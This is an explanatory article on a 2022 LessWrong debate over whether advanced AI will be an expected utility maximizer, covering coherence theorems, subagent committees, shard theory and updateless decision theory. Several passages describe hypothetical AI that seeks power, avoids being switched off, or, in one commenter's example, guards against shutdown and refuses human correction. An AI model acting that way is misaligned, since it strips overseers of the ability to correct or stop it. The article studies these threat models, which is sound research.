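# Why model AIs as expected utility maximizers? DragonGod's 2022 question and the debate about it

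## Expected utility and DragonGod's objections to it as a model of AI

On 27 December 2022, DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, asked why arguments about dangerous AI so often assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. The question was posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many of those arguments took shape. Expected utility maximization is the standard model of rational choice in economics and decision theory. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, calculates the probability-weighted average for each of its options, and chooses the option with the highest average. DragonGod doubted that the AI systems that matter, those at or well beyond human ability, will be expected utility maximizers.

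DragonGod labelled the post "Unsure", warned in a footnote that writing quickly had probably made it sound more confident than DragonGod was, and hoped readers would correct its mistakes. DragonGod wrote it in response to a tweet by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing research group on the dangers of advanced AI. Bensinger asked readers to suppose that an AI's only goal is to make as many granite spheres as it can in the part of the universe it could ever reach. DragonGod took this as a sign that people at the institute still treated the expected utility maximizer as the paradigm of a dangerous AI, but later conceded that this was perhaps an unfair reading.

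### Utilities, lotteries and the four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A lottery is an option with several possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. Suppose a delivery robot can take the motorway or a back road. The motorway gets it there early with probability 0.8 and leaves it stuck in traffic with probability 0.2, while the back road gets it there on time for certain. If its utilities are 10 for early, 7 for on time and 0 for stuck, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the back road has 7, so the robot takes the motorway. If the probability of getting stuck rose to 0.4, the motorway's expected utility would fall to 6 and the robot would take the back road.

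The robot doesn't need to do this sum to count as an expected utility maximizer, as long as some utility function would yield the same choices. The rule also doesn't always favor the option most likely to turn out well. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an outcome worth 1,000 beats a sure outcome worth 9. The philosopher Carlsmith (2022) devotes one part of *On expected utility* to why it can be all right to lose predictably.

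John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences fit this pattern exactly when they satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
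- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of L to the same gamble with M in L's place.

The proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and gambling on the best outcome against the worst. That probability is the outcome's utility. Independence means that replacing every outcome in a lottery with the equally good gamble doesn't change the agent's ranking. A coin flip between outcomes with utilities of 0.6 and 0.2 then becomes a single gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, which is the average of the two utilities. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the agent can put all these gambles in one order. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and unit of a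 temperature scale.

### The coherence argument

None of this gives a reason to expect that an AI will obey the axioms. The usual reason is the coherence argument, which Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky made popular in writing about AI. It has three steps:

1. Capable agents avoid dominated strategies, meaning courses of action that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
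2. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms will, in some situations, pursue a dominated strategy.
3. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms is an expected utility maximizer, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Capable agents must therefore be expected utility maximizers.

The standard illustration of a dominated strategy is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off than if it had made none of them. An agent violates transitivity if it prefers coffee to cocoa, tea to coffee, and cocoa to tea. If such an agent starts with cocoa and will pay a cent to trade its drink for one it prefers, it will trade for coffee, then tea, then cocoa again. It then has the drink it started with and three cents less.

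Philosophers had long discussed this reasoning as an argument about how a person should choose. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, states this version in two steps: anyone who fails to maximize expected utility violates an axiom, and anyone who violates an axiom is disposed to make a sequence of choices that is sure to turn out worse than another they could have made. Applied to AI, the reasoning becomes a prediction that, if waste of this kind is a defect, the developers, competition or the AI itself will tend to remove it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the resulting view that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

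### Agents that pursue goals without a utility function

DragonGod's simplest counterexample is people. Humans plan careers and build rockets, so they are goal-directed in the ordinary sense, yet they are not expected utility maximizers. This shows that an agent can be goal-directed without maximizing expected utility. It is much weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would look like, because human inconsistency might be a flaw that greater capability removes. To answer that objection, DragonGod needed an example of an agent that has no utility function but does not waste resources.

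The alignment researcher John Wentworth had already described one in an essay called *Why Subagents?* As the later *Why Not Subagents?* recounts, Wentworth asked what utility function the world's financial markets have, since they are very hard to exploit and so, on a loose reading of the coherence argument, ought to be maximizing something. He argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders can be inexploitable without having a utility function of its own, because trading shifts wealth among the traders, and those shifts change which trades the market as a whole will accept next.

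Wentworth claimed that any system with a finite set of options and no cycles in its preferences behaves like a committee of subagents. Each subagent has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if it makes no subagent worse off.

For example, an agent might have two subagents, one that cares about pay and one that cares about leisure, and three possible jobs. Job A pays well but leaves little free time, so the pay subagent values it at 3 and the leisure subagent at 1, written (3, 1). Job B is the reverse, (1, 3). Job A-minus is job A after a pay cut, (2, 1).

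| The agent has | Someone offers | Change for pay subagent | Change for leisure subagent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | −2 | +2 | refuses |
| B | A | +2 | −2 | refuses |
| A | A-minus | −1 | 0 | refuses |
| B | A-minus | +1 | −2 | refuses |
| A-minus | A | +1 | 0 | accepts |
| A-minus | B | −1 | +2 | refuses |

Someone who wanted to exploit this agent would try to move it from A to B and then from B to A-minus, a worse version of the job it started with. The pay subagent blocks the move to B. If the agent started with B, the leisure subagent would block the move to A-minus. Every trade the agent accepts leaves at least one subagent better off, or leaves both as well off as before, so no series of trades can leave the agent with a worse version of something it gave up.

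Yet no single utility function fits these choices. If either A or B had higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it, but it refuses both trades. If A and B had equal utility, A-minus would be worse than B, because it is worse than A. The agent would then trade A-minus for B, but it refuses that trade too. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is slightly improved, and it violates completeness.

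The outcome such an agent reaches can depend on its history. If it is unemployed and is offered job A before job B, it will take A and stay there, but it would have stayed with B if B had been offered first. Wentworth gave the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are not wasteful, but a ranking of cities alone cannot describe them.

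DragonGod therefore concluded that expected utility maximization is not the limit or the ideal form of agency. A utility function requires one fixed ranking of everything, and DragonGod thought this might be unreasonable to expect of humans, animals or existing AI systems. The subagent model shows that an agent can lack such a ranking and still turn down every bad trade. But if an unemployed agent gets both offers at once, it would gain from either, and the veto rule does not determine which it takes. Wentworth also worked only with definite outcomes and left the extension to lotteries as an open conjecture, which matters for a debate about *expected* utility. Wentworth has since revised the argument.

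### What training might produce

So an agent without a utility function is possible. DragonGod also argued that training is more likely to produce such an agent than an expected utility maximizer.

Here DragonGod drew on shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how learning systems come to have values. It holds that an agent's values consist of shards, which are learned influences on decisions that are active only in certain contexts. A person might have one shard that becomes active at the sight of cake and another that becomes active at the gym. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for good results, strengthens some shards and weakens others. DragonGod reasoned that if an agent's active preferences depend on the situation, the agent has no fixed ranking of outcomes for a utility function to express. DragonGod added that this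 would explain many of the inconsistencies that researchers observe in human choices. Shard theory was a hypothesis, however, and DragonGod later called its account of how values form "lacking", though more plausible than the alternative.

Turner had also argued that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that a system trained on reward need not want reward or try to maximize it. In the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning, after the system acts, the training algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings so that the action becomes more likely in similar situations, and the reward determines how large the adjustment is. A robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee gets better at whatever it was doing beforehand, such as finding the kitchen and gripping the cup. It can improve this way without having any concept of the reward, let alone pursuing it. In the phrase DragonGod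 quoted, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into agents". This does not rule out a trained agent that seeks reward.

DragonGod also said that no known training method selects for expected utility maximizers. In DragonGod's view, the most capable and economically important AI systems of 2022 were not agents. Later systems have made that description out of date. DragonGod argued that under strong enough selection, non-agent systems might become generally intelligent without becoming agents, and that an expected utility maximizer is only one kind of agent.

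DragonGod suggested that expected utility maximization is "anti-natural" to selection for general intelligence. Evolution produced capable minds by search, and gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small corrections, is also a search process. The minds evolution produced are not expected utility maximizers, and DragonGod saw no sign that systems trained by gradient descent were becoming maximizers. Designing a generally capable maximizer on purpose might be the only way to get one. DragonGod pointed out that nobody knows how to do that, and that programmers cannot even write an image classifier by hand.

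DragonGod also doubted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. DragonGod accepted that it might hold in theory, but not for systems produced by a search process, because the task limits how much intelligence the search selects for. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe requires very little, so even strong selection for it will produce only a weak system. Go requires far more, but DragonGod did not expect selection for it to lead to general intelligence either.

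These are different claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. If evolution and gradient descent have so far produced no expected utility maximizers, that is a fair reason to doubt that such processes reliably select *for* them. "Anti-natural" suggests that the processes select *against* them, and DragonGod had little evidence for that beyond the same observation. DragonGod claimed only to be "seriously entertaining" the hypothesis.

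### Why DragonGod still expected danger

DragonGod planned to keep working on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that would kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and did not take these objections as reassurance about AI.

The main reason was instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different goals tend to need the same means. An agent that wants almost anything can use more resources and has reason to avoid being switched off. DragonGod held that this applies to goal-directed systems in general, and again used humans as the example, since people seek money and influence without a tidy utility function driving them.

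DragonGod also expected selection to favor AI systems that seek power, because they would be more useful economically, some humans want power and would presumably build such systems, and systems that promote themselves tend to spread. DragonGod also thought competition among many AI systems could be terrible for people, even if each system responded sensibly to the others. People might gradually lose ground until they died out. In the near term, DragonGod foresaw disempowerment rather than extinction, with humans surviving but no longer controlling what happens to them.

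If the danger does not depend on expected utility maximization, then arguing as though it did is, in DragonGod's view, somewhere between distracting and actively harmful. It draws attention away from likelier routes to disaster. It may also backfire, since people who see that an argument is bad can reasonably become less confident in its conclusion.

### Strong coherence: the 2023 follow-up

In *Contra Strong Coherence*, published on 4 March 2023, DragonGod defined the idea being criticized more precisely. A system is strongly coherent if it has final goals that never change. More formally, its decisions are close to those that would maximize expected value according to "a single fixed utility function over states".

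With this definition, DragonGod no longer objected to coherence as such and accepted that agents may well avoid strictly dominated strategies. Turner, whom DragonGod quoted, compared utility to a measuring stick. Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds can use utility to avoid wasting resources that could have brought more of either, without acquiring a single utility function for every context. On this view, agents face pressure to avoid waste, but their values can still change.

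By now DragonGod thought that even Wentworth's committee model did not describe people well, because its subagents have fixed utility functions, while human preferences change over time and affect behavior more in some situations than in others.

The follow-up also added evidence from mammals. Fear, play, friendship and love presumably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet humans and other mammals seem to value them for their own sake. Selection for reproductive fitness produced creatures with many values, none of which is reproductive fitness itself. DragonGod called this strong evidence against fixed final goals. It is good evidence that selecting for an objective need not produce something that has that objective. It is weaker evidence on whether the resulting values could be fixed, or whether a single utility function could combine them.

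In 2022 DragonGod presented the danger from AI as independent of whether AIs are expected utility maximizers, mainly because of instrumental convergence. In 2023 DragonGod listed instrumental convergence among the ideas that would need rethinking if strong coherence was a mistake, because it might appear in a very different form, if at all, in systems whose goals can change. This made it less certain that the danger would remain without expected utility maximizers.

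Several commenters thought that AI systems would eventually become strongly coherent, whatever training produced at first. One argued that a superintelligent system made of shards would tidy its messy internals into something like a utility function to get more of what it wanted. The commenter added that humans and animals are no guide here, since they cannot rewrite themselves. DragonGod replied that this assumed the conclusion, because an agent with changeable values has no obvious reason to want permanent ones. DragonGod would refuse a pill that turned whoever took it into an expected utility maximizer.

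Another commenter granted the point about self-modification but asked what would stop such agents from building a maximizer as a separate machine, for example by putting a mind inside a loop that scores its plans. DragonGod answered that people do not know how to design a competent maximizer and that future intelligent systems would not know either. This is a weaker position than "anti-natural" because it rests on a limit to engineering skill. The commenter expected AI systems to overcome that limit even if humans did not.

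DragonGod described the whole follow-up as low-confidence speculation and asked for evidence that could settle the matter, including research into which environments and training objectives select for coherence, studies of how game-playing systems such as AlphaStar work internally, and demonstrations of systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater size.

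## The answers the post drew

Few who answered DragonGod claimed that advanced AI would be an expected utility maximizer in the strict sense. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with the whole post. Others attributed the focus on maximizers to habit. One LessWrong commenter traced it to the site's early interest in decision theory and to the thought experiment of an AI that maximizes paperclips, which newcomers still encounter before anything more realistic. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy, *Why The Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers?*, called the focus "a holdover from early days of AI theorizing". Several answers, however, offered good reasons for the habit.

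### Where capabilities come from

The LessWrong writer tailcalled asked where an AI gets its capabilities. In older AI, programmers supplied them with hand-written rules. A language model such as GPT-3 gets them by learning to imitate text in which people describe useful things they have done. A consequentialist system, which chooses actions for their predicted consequences, can find out for itself what works.

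tailcalled thought that imitation, with some further training on human feedback, might bring AI to the frontier of human ability, where one system matches the best person at every task. That would already be superhuman, since no one person is that good at everything. But an imitator cannot extend its own capabilities, so tailcalled expected anything far beyond the frontier to need consequentialism, and took utility maximization to be the essence of consequentialism.

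That last step is the weak one. tailcalled conceded that a group of consequentialists working together need not maximize any utility function, but held that the group's power would still come mainly from the maximizers inside it. DragonGod could accept this, because Wentworth's committee of subagents is such a group. The argument gives a reason to expect AI that chooses by consequences, which is a weaker conclusion than expecting AI to have a single utility function.

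Someone objected that models trained on protein sequences learn to predict proteins without imitating humans. tailcalled replied that those capabilities came from evolution, which is a consequentialist optimizer. In an expanded version of the answer, *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, tailcalled also counted gradient descent and classical reinforcement learning as consequentialist. This broad reading makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about what an AI will be like. Evolution fits the reading, but DragonGod had already pointed out that the minds it produced are not expected utility maximizers.

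DragonGod disagreed most with the idea that imitation has a ceiling near human ability. DragonGod thought that a system under strong selection becomes as capable as its task requires, and that predicting a large and varied enough body of text requires general intelligence. If so, language models could in principle far surpass humans. In later comments (collected on LessWrong under *All of DragonGod's Comments + Replies*), DragonGod argued that predicting human text takes vastly superhuman ability, because the predictor must model whatever processes produced the text, and much of the text reports facts about the world.

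The commenter cubefox was not persuaded, arguing that perfectly imitating a chimpanzee would probably also take superhuman intelligence, but the result would only ever behave like a chimpanzee. Similarly, fusion power plants are not better than fission plants just because they are harder to build. cubefox was right that a task's difficulty doesn't show how useful the result will be. Still, such a perfect imitator would have abilities that no chimpanzee has, and further training might put them to other uses. Developers have since added so much reinforcement learning to language models that researchers can no longer use the strongest ones to test what imitation alone can do.

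### A model that people can reason with

Other answers defended expected utility maximization as a tool for thinking, whatever real AI systems turn out to be like. According to one, people overuse the theory because they have no good mathematics for goal-directed systems that don't fully satisfy its assumptions. Completeness, for instance, is a strong assumption. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it, but in his theory an agent's preferences no longer determine a unique utility function.

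The earlier example of the two subagents shows the problem with this. Among the three jobs, the committee's only firm preference was for job A over A-minus, the same job after a pay cut. If we weight pay and leisure equally, A scores 2, B scores 2 and A-minus scores 1.5. If we put nine-tenths of the weight on pay, they score 2.8, 1.2 and 1.9. Both functions rank A above A-minus, but the first ranks B above A-minus and the second ranks it below. Neither lets us predict that the committee will refuse to trade B for A-minus and also refuse the reverse trade. So the lack of a better formalism is a real obstacle and explains why the model is popular, but it is no reason to think the model fits.

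Another commenter made a more substantial argument, based on reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not change its own way of deciding even if it could. A maximizer looks stable at first sight because replacing its utility function would usually lead to worse outcomes by the standard of its current one. The commenter claimed only that expected utility maximization was the "least obviously reflectively unstable thing" they knew of, not that maximizers really are stable or that agents in general tend to become maximizers.

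Stability is useful because it allows prediction. If researchers could give an AI a good utility function and knew the AI would keep it, they could predict something about the long run. A wider class of agents might be more realistic, but it would have fewer fixed properties to reason from, which the commenter thought could make the problem harder. Nobody knows how to align even a maximizer, although assuming one already removes much of the difficulty.

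DragonGod replied that maximizers are probably anti-natural to selection for general capability. The commenter answered that "natural" can refer to the first system that barely counts as generally intelligent or to a highly capable system that can read and rewrite itself. DragonGod's evidence from evolution and gradient descent is about how intelligent systems start out, while the stability argument is about how they end up, so both could be right.

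A stronger objection is that the classical theory places the agent outside the world it acts on. Its calculations use no energy and give off no heat, there are no copies of it, and it cannot modify itself. Because the theory leaves out self-modification, it cannot prove that an agent would choose to leave itself unmodified, so the argument for stability rests on an informal extension of the theory.

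An advocate of the free energy principle, the idea that lasting systems behave as if minimizing surprise, proposed a different end point for agents. An agent would predict its environment perfectly and become so entangled with it that an observer could not tell the two apart. The defender of maximizers asked whether this meant that all agents eventually turn into something like a rock.

Some people may not mean "expected utility maximization" literally. One commenter thought the phrase could stand for whatever theory of rational choice philosophers eventually accept, for the decision procedure of a reflectively stable superintelligence, or for that of a very capable consequentialist AI that is not yet reflectively stable. The commenter searched their own writing, found no case where they had used the phrase this way, and guessed that they had been silently interpreting it this way when reading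 other people.

This charitable reading has a drawback. An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes, because an average cannot be higher than the highest number in it. Someone pointed out in reply that a superintelligence's real decision procedure might not have that property, and that people who use the phrase loosely may assume it does without noticing. The only example they offered, tentatively, was the expectation that a powerful optimizer will pick extreme solutions.

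### Garrabrant's objection to utility theory

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a rational agent could well prefer a gamble to each of its outcomes. In his answer, he went further than DragonGod's post and called utility theory "a theoretical mistake", which is a much stronger claim than saying that humans lack utility functions.

Suppose two partners want to live in different cities, and as a couple they prefer tossing a coin to settling on either city, because the toss is fair. The coin picks one partner's city. If they now consider only the options that remain, they still prefer a new toss to that city, so they keep tossing and never move. If they instead stick to the plan they made before the first toss, they move there. Garrabrant calls an agent that acts this second way updateless. It chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after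 each possible observation, as if it had not yet observed anything, and it still cares about the possibilities that did not come true.

Garrabrant located the mistake in the passage of Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* that defends the independence axiom. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million, but would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is equivalent to tossing a coin, then facing the first choice on heads and getting nothing on tails. Preferring the $1 million option in the first choice and the $5 million option in the second therefore violates independence.

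Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A lever has two settings, A for the million and B for the gamble, and it starts at A. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move it to B. After the coin lands heads, the choice is between a certain million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move the lever back to A, and has spent two pennies to end up with the original setting.

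The pump works only if the person pays the second penny, and they pay it only because, having seen heads, they stop caring about what would have happened on tails. An updateless agent with the same preferences pays one penny, for a change it wanted, and then leaves the lever alone. Without the toss, it would have taken the certain million. The lever case suggests that an updateless agent can violate the independence axiom and still be consistent over time, because it keeps to its policy. One commenter had thought that such an agent must already accept independence to be consistent.

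A commenter called Optimization Process found it "crazy" for an agent to care about a possibility it knows to be false, since the agent can no longer affect what happens there. Garrabrant pointed to the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment where the agent can. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $50. On heads, it gives the agent $1 million only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

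| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$50 | +$1,000,000 | +$499,975 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that has seen tails and considers only what can still happen will refuse to pay, because paying would only lose it $50. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to be one that pays, and would have rewritten itself to pay if it could, so it is not reflectively stable. This is the reasoning behind Garrabrant's claim that "reflectively stable agents are updateless".

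A later commenter described a symmetrical version that removes the bad luck. With the same amounts, the predictor asks for $50 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $1 million if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays ends up with $999,950 either way, and one that refuses gets nothing.

Paying in the original case does not violate independence. One reader of the exchange called paying P, refusing N, and the result on heads M. The agent prefers N to P, because paying loses $50, yet it prefers an even chance of P or M to an even chance of N or M. These preferences would violate independence if M were the same in both gambles, but the reader also noticed that M is $1 million in one and nothing in the other. With the actual sums written in, the gambles have no part in common, so the axiom does not apply to them. An agent that pays is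 choosing the policy with the highest expected payoff.

So the mugging supports updatelessness but doesn't count against independence. In the lever example, however, an agent violates the axiom without being any worse off. A defender of the axiom could redescribe the outcomes there too, for example by counting "nothing, after giving up a certain million" as worse than plain "nothing". This saves independence, but it adds a new outcome to fit the choice, whereas the redescription in the mugging only corrects the sums of money. With enough freedom to add outcomes, a defender can make any behavior fit the axiom. DragonGod argued similarly elsewhere that the coherence arguments lose their force once a utility function ranges over whole histories.

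Other commenters asked how Garrabrant's view fitted with existing work. Updateless decision theory, the best-known proposal of this kind, and the related functional decision theory both tell an agent to maximize expected utility. Garrabrant agreed that they do, but thought that their inventors had not followed the idea through. Eric Chen asked whether an updateless agent with suitably coherent preferences would still have a utility function. Garrabrant answered that it would if its preferences satisfied the independence axiom, but that there was no good argument that they should. The agent could rank all lotteries in an order that violates the axiom and choose the policy that leads to the one it ranks highest.

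Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, thought both sides' arguments were incomplete. Coherence is a relation between several decisions, but an updateless agent makes only one, its choice of policy, which has nothing to cohere with. Garrabrant accepted this and saw no reason to expect utility functions. Nesov thought that any decision theory needs some notion of coherence, even if nobody has yet said what kind, and concluded that expected utility is "no more a mistake than updatelessness".

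Garrabrant's argument removes one of the main supports for independence but leaves open whether the axiom is true. It also has little to do with the systems people train today. When someone asked whether machine learning would produce updateless systems, Garrabrant said probably not, at least by the time humans lose control. But systems that understand themselves and can easily rewrite themselves might become updateless quickly. That weakens the defense from reflective stability, because the pressure that was supposed to give such systems a utility function could equally make them updateless, and then they would not need one.

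### Granite spheres and agents with many goals

The tweet that prompted DragonGod's post, about an AI whose only goal is to make granite spheres, led to a separate argument. One commenter said the tweet relied only on an agent having goals and being fairly good at achieving them, not on expected utility. Those two traits are enough for instrumental convergence, as DragonGod had also argued.

Another commenter listed agents that could make many spheres while breaking the rules of expected utility. One has all the usual human biases. Another works on spheres for one second in five and spends the rest of its time making sure nobody turns it off. A third changes its goal whenever certain cosmic rays hit it, but never lets humans correct it. DragonGod conceded the point about the tweet but maintained the objection to expected utility, which did not depend on the tweet.

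The commenter who had defended the tweet also questioned the use of shard theory, arguing that an agent can have different influences on its behavior at different times and still make coherent choices. Training might well reinforce a habit of checking for coherence, for example, since agents with that habit would waste less. Before concluding from shards that an agent is not a maximizer, DragonGod would have to answer the arguments that maximizing is useful, and the shards would then add nothing.

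DragonGod still thought that an AI with several objectives would be much safer than one with a single simple goal, and that it would probably care about humans or other agents. Someone doubted that the difference mattered much, because an AI with competing preferences would still make sure it reached the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where it cannot satisfy one preference better without satisfying another less well. DragonGod replied that the frontier looks very different from the optimum of a single objective. That is true, but if none of the objectives concerns people, every point on the frontier could be bad for them.

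DragonGod also expected something like morality to emerge, because agents benefit from cooperating. One critic answered that they benefit only when each side can enforce the bargain, and that humans could not hold a superhuman AI to a contract, just as animals cannot hold humans to one. The critic later changed their mind about what followed from this, reasoning that developers can reward an AI's good behavior and edit its internal workings directly, so they may not need the AI to benefit from cooperating.

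The longest exchange was between a skeptic and a defender of shard theory. The skeptic worried that if only one of an AI's many objectives favored human values, humans might get a small share of the universe and lose most of the future's potential value. The skeptic also worried that even that objective might have to favor human values in exactly the right way to avoid some kind of dystopia.

The defender thought it much easier to align some of an AI's motivations than all of them, and that the more interests share influence over its decisions, the more likely it is that some are good. The defender also thought the phrase "exactly the right way" conflated two worries. One is that the AI's values must hold up even when the AI searches for the plan that scores highest on them. The defender considered that task hopeless but thought realistic agents do not work that way. The other is that small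 differences in how the AI cares about people could greatly affect how well it treats them. The defender found this worry plausible and thought the problem may be very hard.

The skeptic suspected that shard theory looked promising partly because it was still too vague for anyone to see how it would fail. The skeptic asked how the shards would settle their conflicts and, if one of them had learned a distorted version of human values, what would correct it before the agent stopped changing. The defender called these "great points", offered no solutions, and agreed that nobody should drop other approaches for shard theory.

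## What the coherence theorems prove

Much of this discussion was about what real AI systems would be like, but two researchers have criticized the coherence argument itself. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that its conclusion is almost empty, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems people cite don't lead to that conclusion.

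### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Shah's argument starts from an agent's policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history. A history is the full record of what the agent has observed and done so far. Let U(h, a) equal 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score.

Consider a robot that only ever twitches, and compare it with a robot that makes one exception to fetch coffee:

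| Step | Twitching robot | Utility | Robot that makes an exception | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | twitches | 1 | twitches | 1 |
| 2 | twitches | 1 | fetches coffee | 0 |
| 3 | twitches | 1 | twitches | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | | 2 |

By this measure, fetching coffee is a mistake and the twitching robot is a perfect expected utility maximizer, although hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nobody can exploit it, since it never accepts a trade. Shah added that it could even be intelligent, if some part of it predicted the future accurately but those predictions never affected its movements. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that conclusion relies on what we know about engineers and doesn't follow from the axioms.

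The construction needs a small repair if the robot can break. Suppose the second twitch would knock it off a table, but holding still for that one step would let it twitch ten more times. Twitching scores 2 in total and holding still scores 11, so U gives a higher score to a robot that protects itself. One of the researchers who had published the construction earlier gave a fix, which is to score every later step 0 after any departure from the policy. Holding still then scores only 1. An agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible might protect itself and gather resources, as Shah accepted, but a random number generator wired to some motors would not.

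All of this assumes that utility can depend on whole histories. If it could depend only on the state of the world at one moment, such as which drink an agent holds, no utility function would fit the earlier agent that paid three cents to get back to the cocoa it started with, because cocoa would have to be worth more than itself. If histories count, "cocoa after three trades" is a different outcome from "cocoa at the start" and can be worth paying three cents for. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI would care only about momentary states. Such states also leave out things that people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise.

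Two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, continuity and independence, are about gambles, so they don't apply in a world without chance, and little remains beyond transitivity. Shah thought that if AI is dangerous, it should be just as dangerous in a world it could predict perfectly. But transitivity only means that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C, and nobody could infer a catastrophe from that alone.

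Shah regards the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. A full list of an agent's choices between ten outcomes has 45 entries, one for each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Gambles over those outcomes add infinitely many options, but ten utilities, one per outcome, still determine the agent's choices among them. Those utilities can be any numbers, though, and how dangerous the agent is depends on which numbers they are.

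The alarming predictions about maximizers therefore need a premise beyond the coherence theorems. Omohundro assumes that AI systems have goals when he argues that they will seek resources and defend those goals. The fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous also depends on the function expressing some large aim. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others. If it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the worst result of that mistake is that he stubs his toe.

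Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, accepted the construction but thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky. Kosoy thought the theorems were meant to show that expected utility is the right model for an agent that already has goals, not that agents have goals. Kosoy conceded that even this means little unless the utility function is limited in some way. Shah answered that he had deliberately left that point out, because his post was only about which arguments are valid. He thought people probably would build goal-directed AI, but for reasons that don't come from coherence theorems.

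Wentworth called the claim that all behavior maximizes expected utility "wildly misleading" and suggested giving the theorems content by fixing what counts as a resource. Some systems then waste that resource and others don't. For example, a bacterium has to use energy efficiently, and biologists can check whether it does. Shah agreed, but pointed out that this adds the assumption that the agent wants more of the resource and has no preferences about how it gets used.

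Turner instead assumed that the reward for each state of the world is picked at random, and proved that under most of the resulting reward functions a farsighted agent does best by keeping many options open. Twitching is best under only a small fraction of them. Developers don't pick rewards at random, though Turner doubted that this mattered much. Others answer that training would remove odd preferences over histories, but that is a claim about training rather than a theorem.

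Researchers also lack an agreed definition of a goal, which they would need to state the missing premise exactly. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on definitions of goals and beliefs that would let researchers measure them in an AI system.

### What the theorems assume

Some agents fail to maximize expected utility if outcomes are things like jobs or drinks and we consider what the agents would choose across many situations, even though Shah's construction seems to rule out such failures. The coherence argument requires a theorem that these agents will pursue dominated strategies. Thornley reviewed the theorems that people usually cite and found that none of them proves this.

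Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about trades or losses, so it gives no reason to think that breaking an axiom leaves an agent worse off. The same is true of Leonard Savage's later theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Some of the other results on Thornley's list concern only an agent's beliefs.

The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. Take the delivery robot from the start of the debate, add a slow farm track to its options, and suppose that it doesn't know how likely a traffic jam is:

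| Route | Utility if the motorway is clear | Utility if it is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 |
| Back road | 7 | 7 |
| Farm track | 5 | 5 |

The back road beats the farm track in both cases, so taking the track is a dominated strategy. The track also never maximizes expected utility, whatever the chance of a clear run. The motorway is best when that chance is above 0.7, and the back road is best when it is below. So the undominated strategies are exactly those that maximize expected utility for some chance of a clear run, and the theorem generalizes this.

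But every cell of the table already contains a number. A robot that couldn't compare arriving early with saving fuel would have no numbers to put there, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, which are a large part of what the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

Completeness needs an argument, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh bill. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make them prefer it. This is a preferential gap, like the committee's gap between its two jobs.

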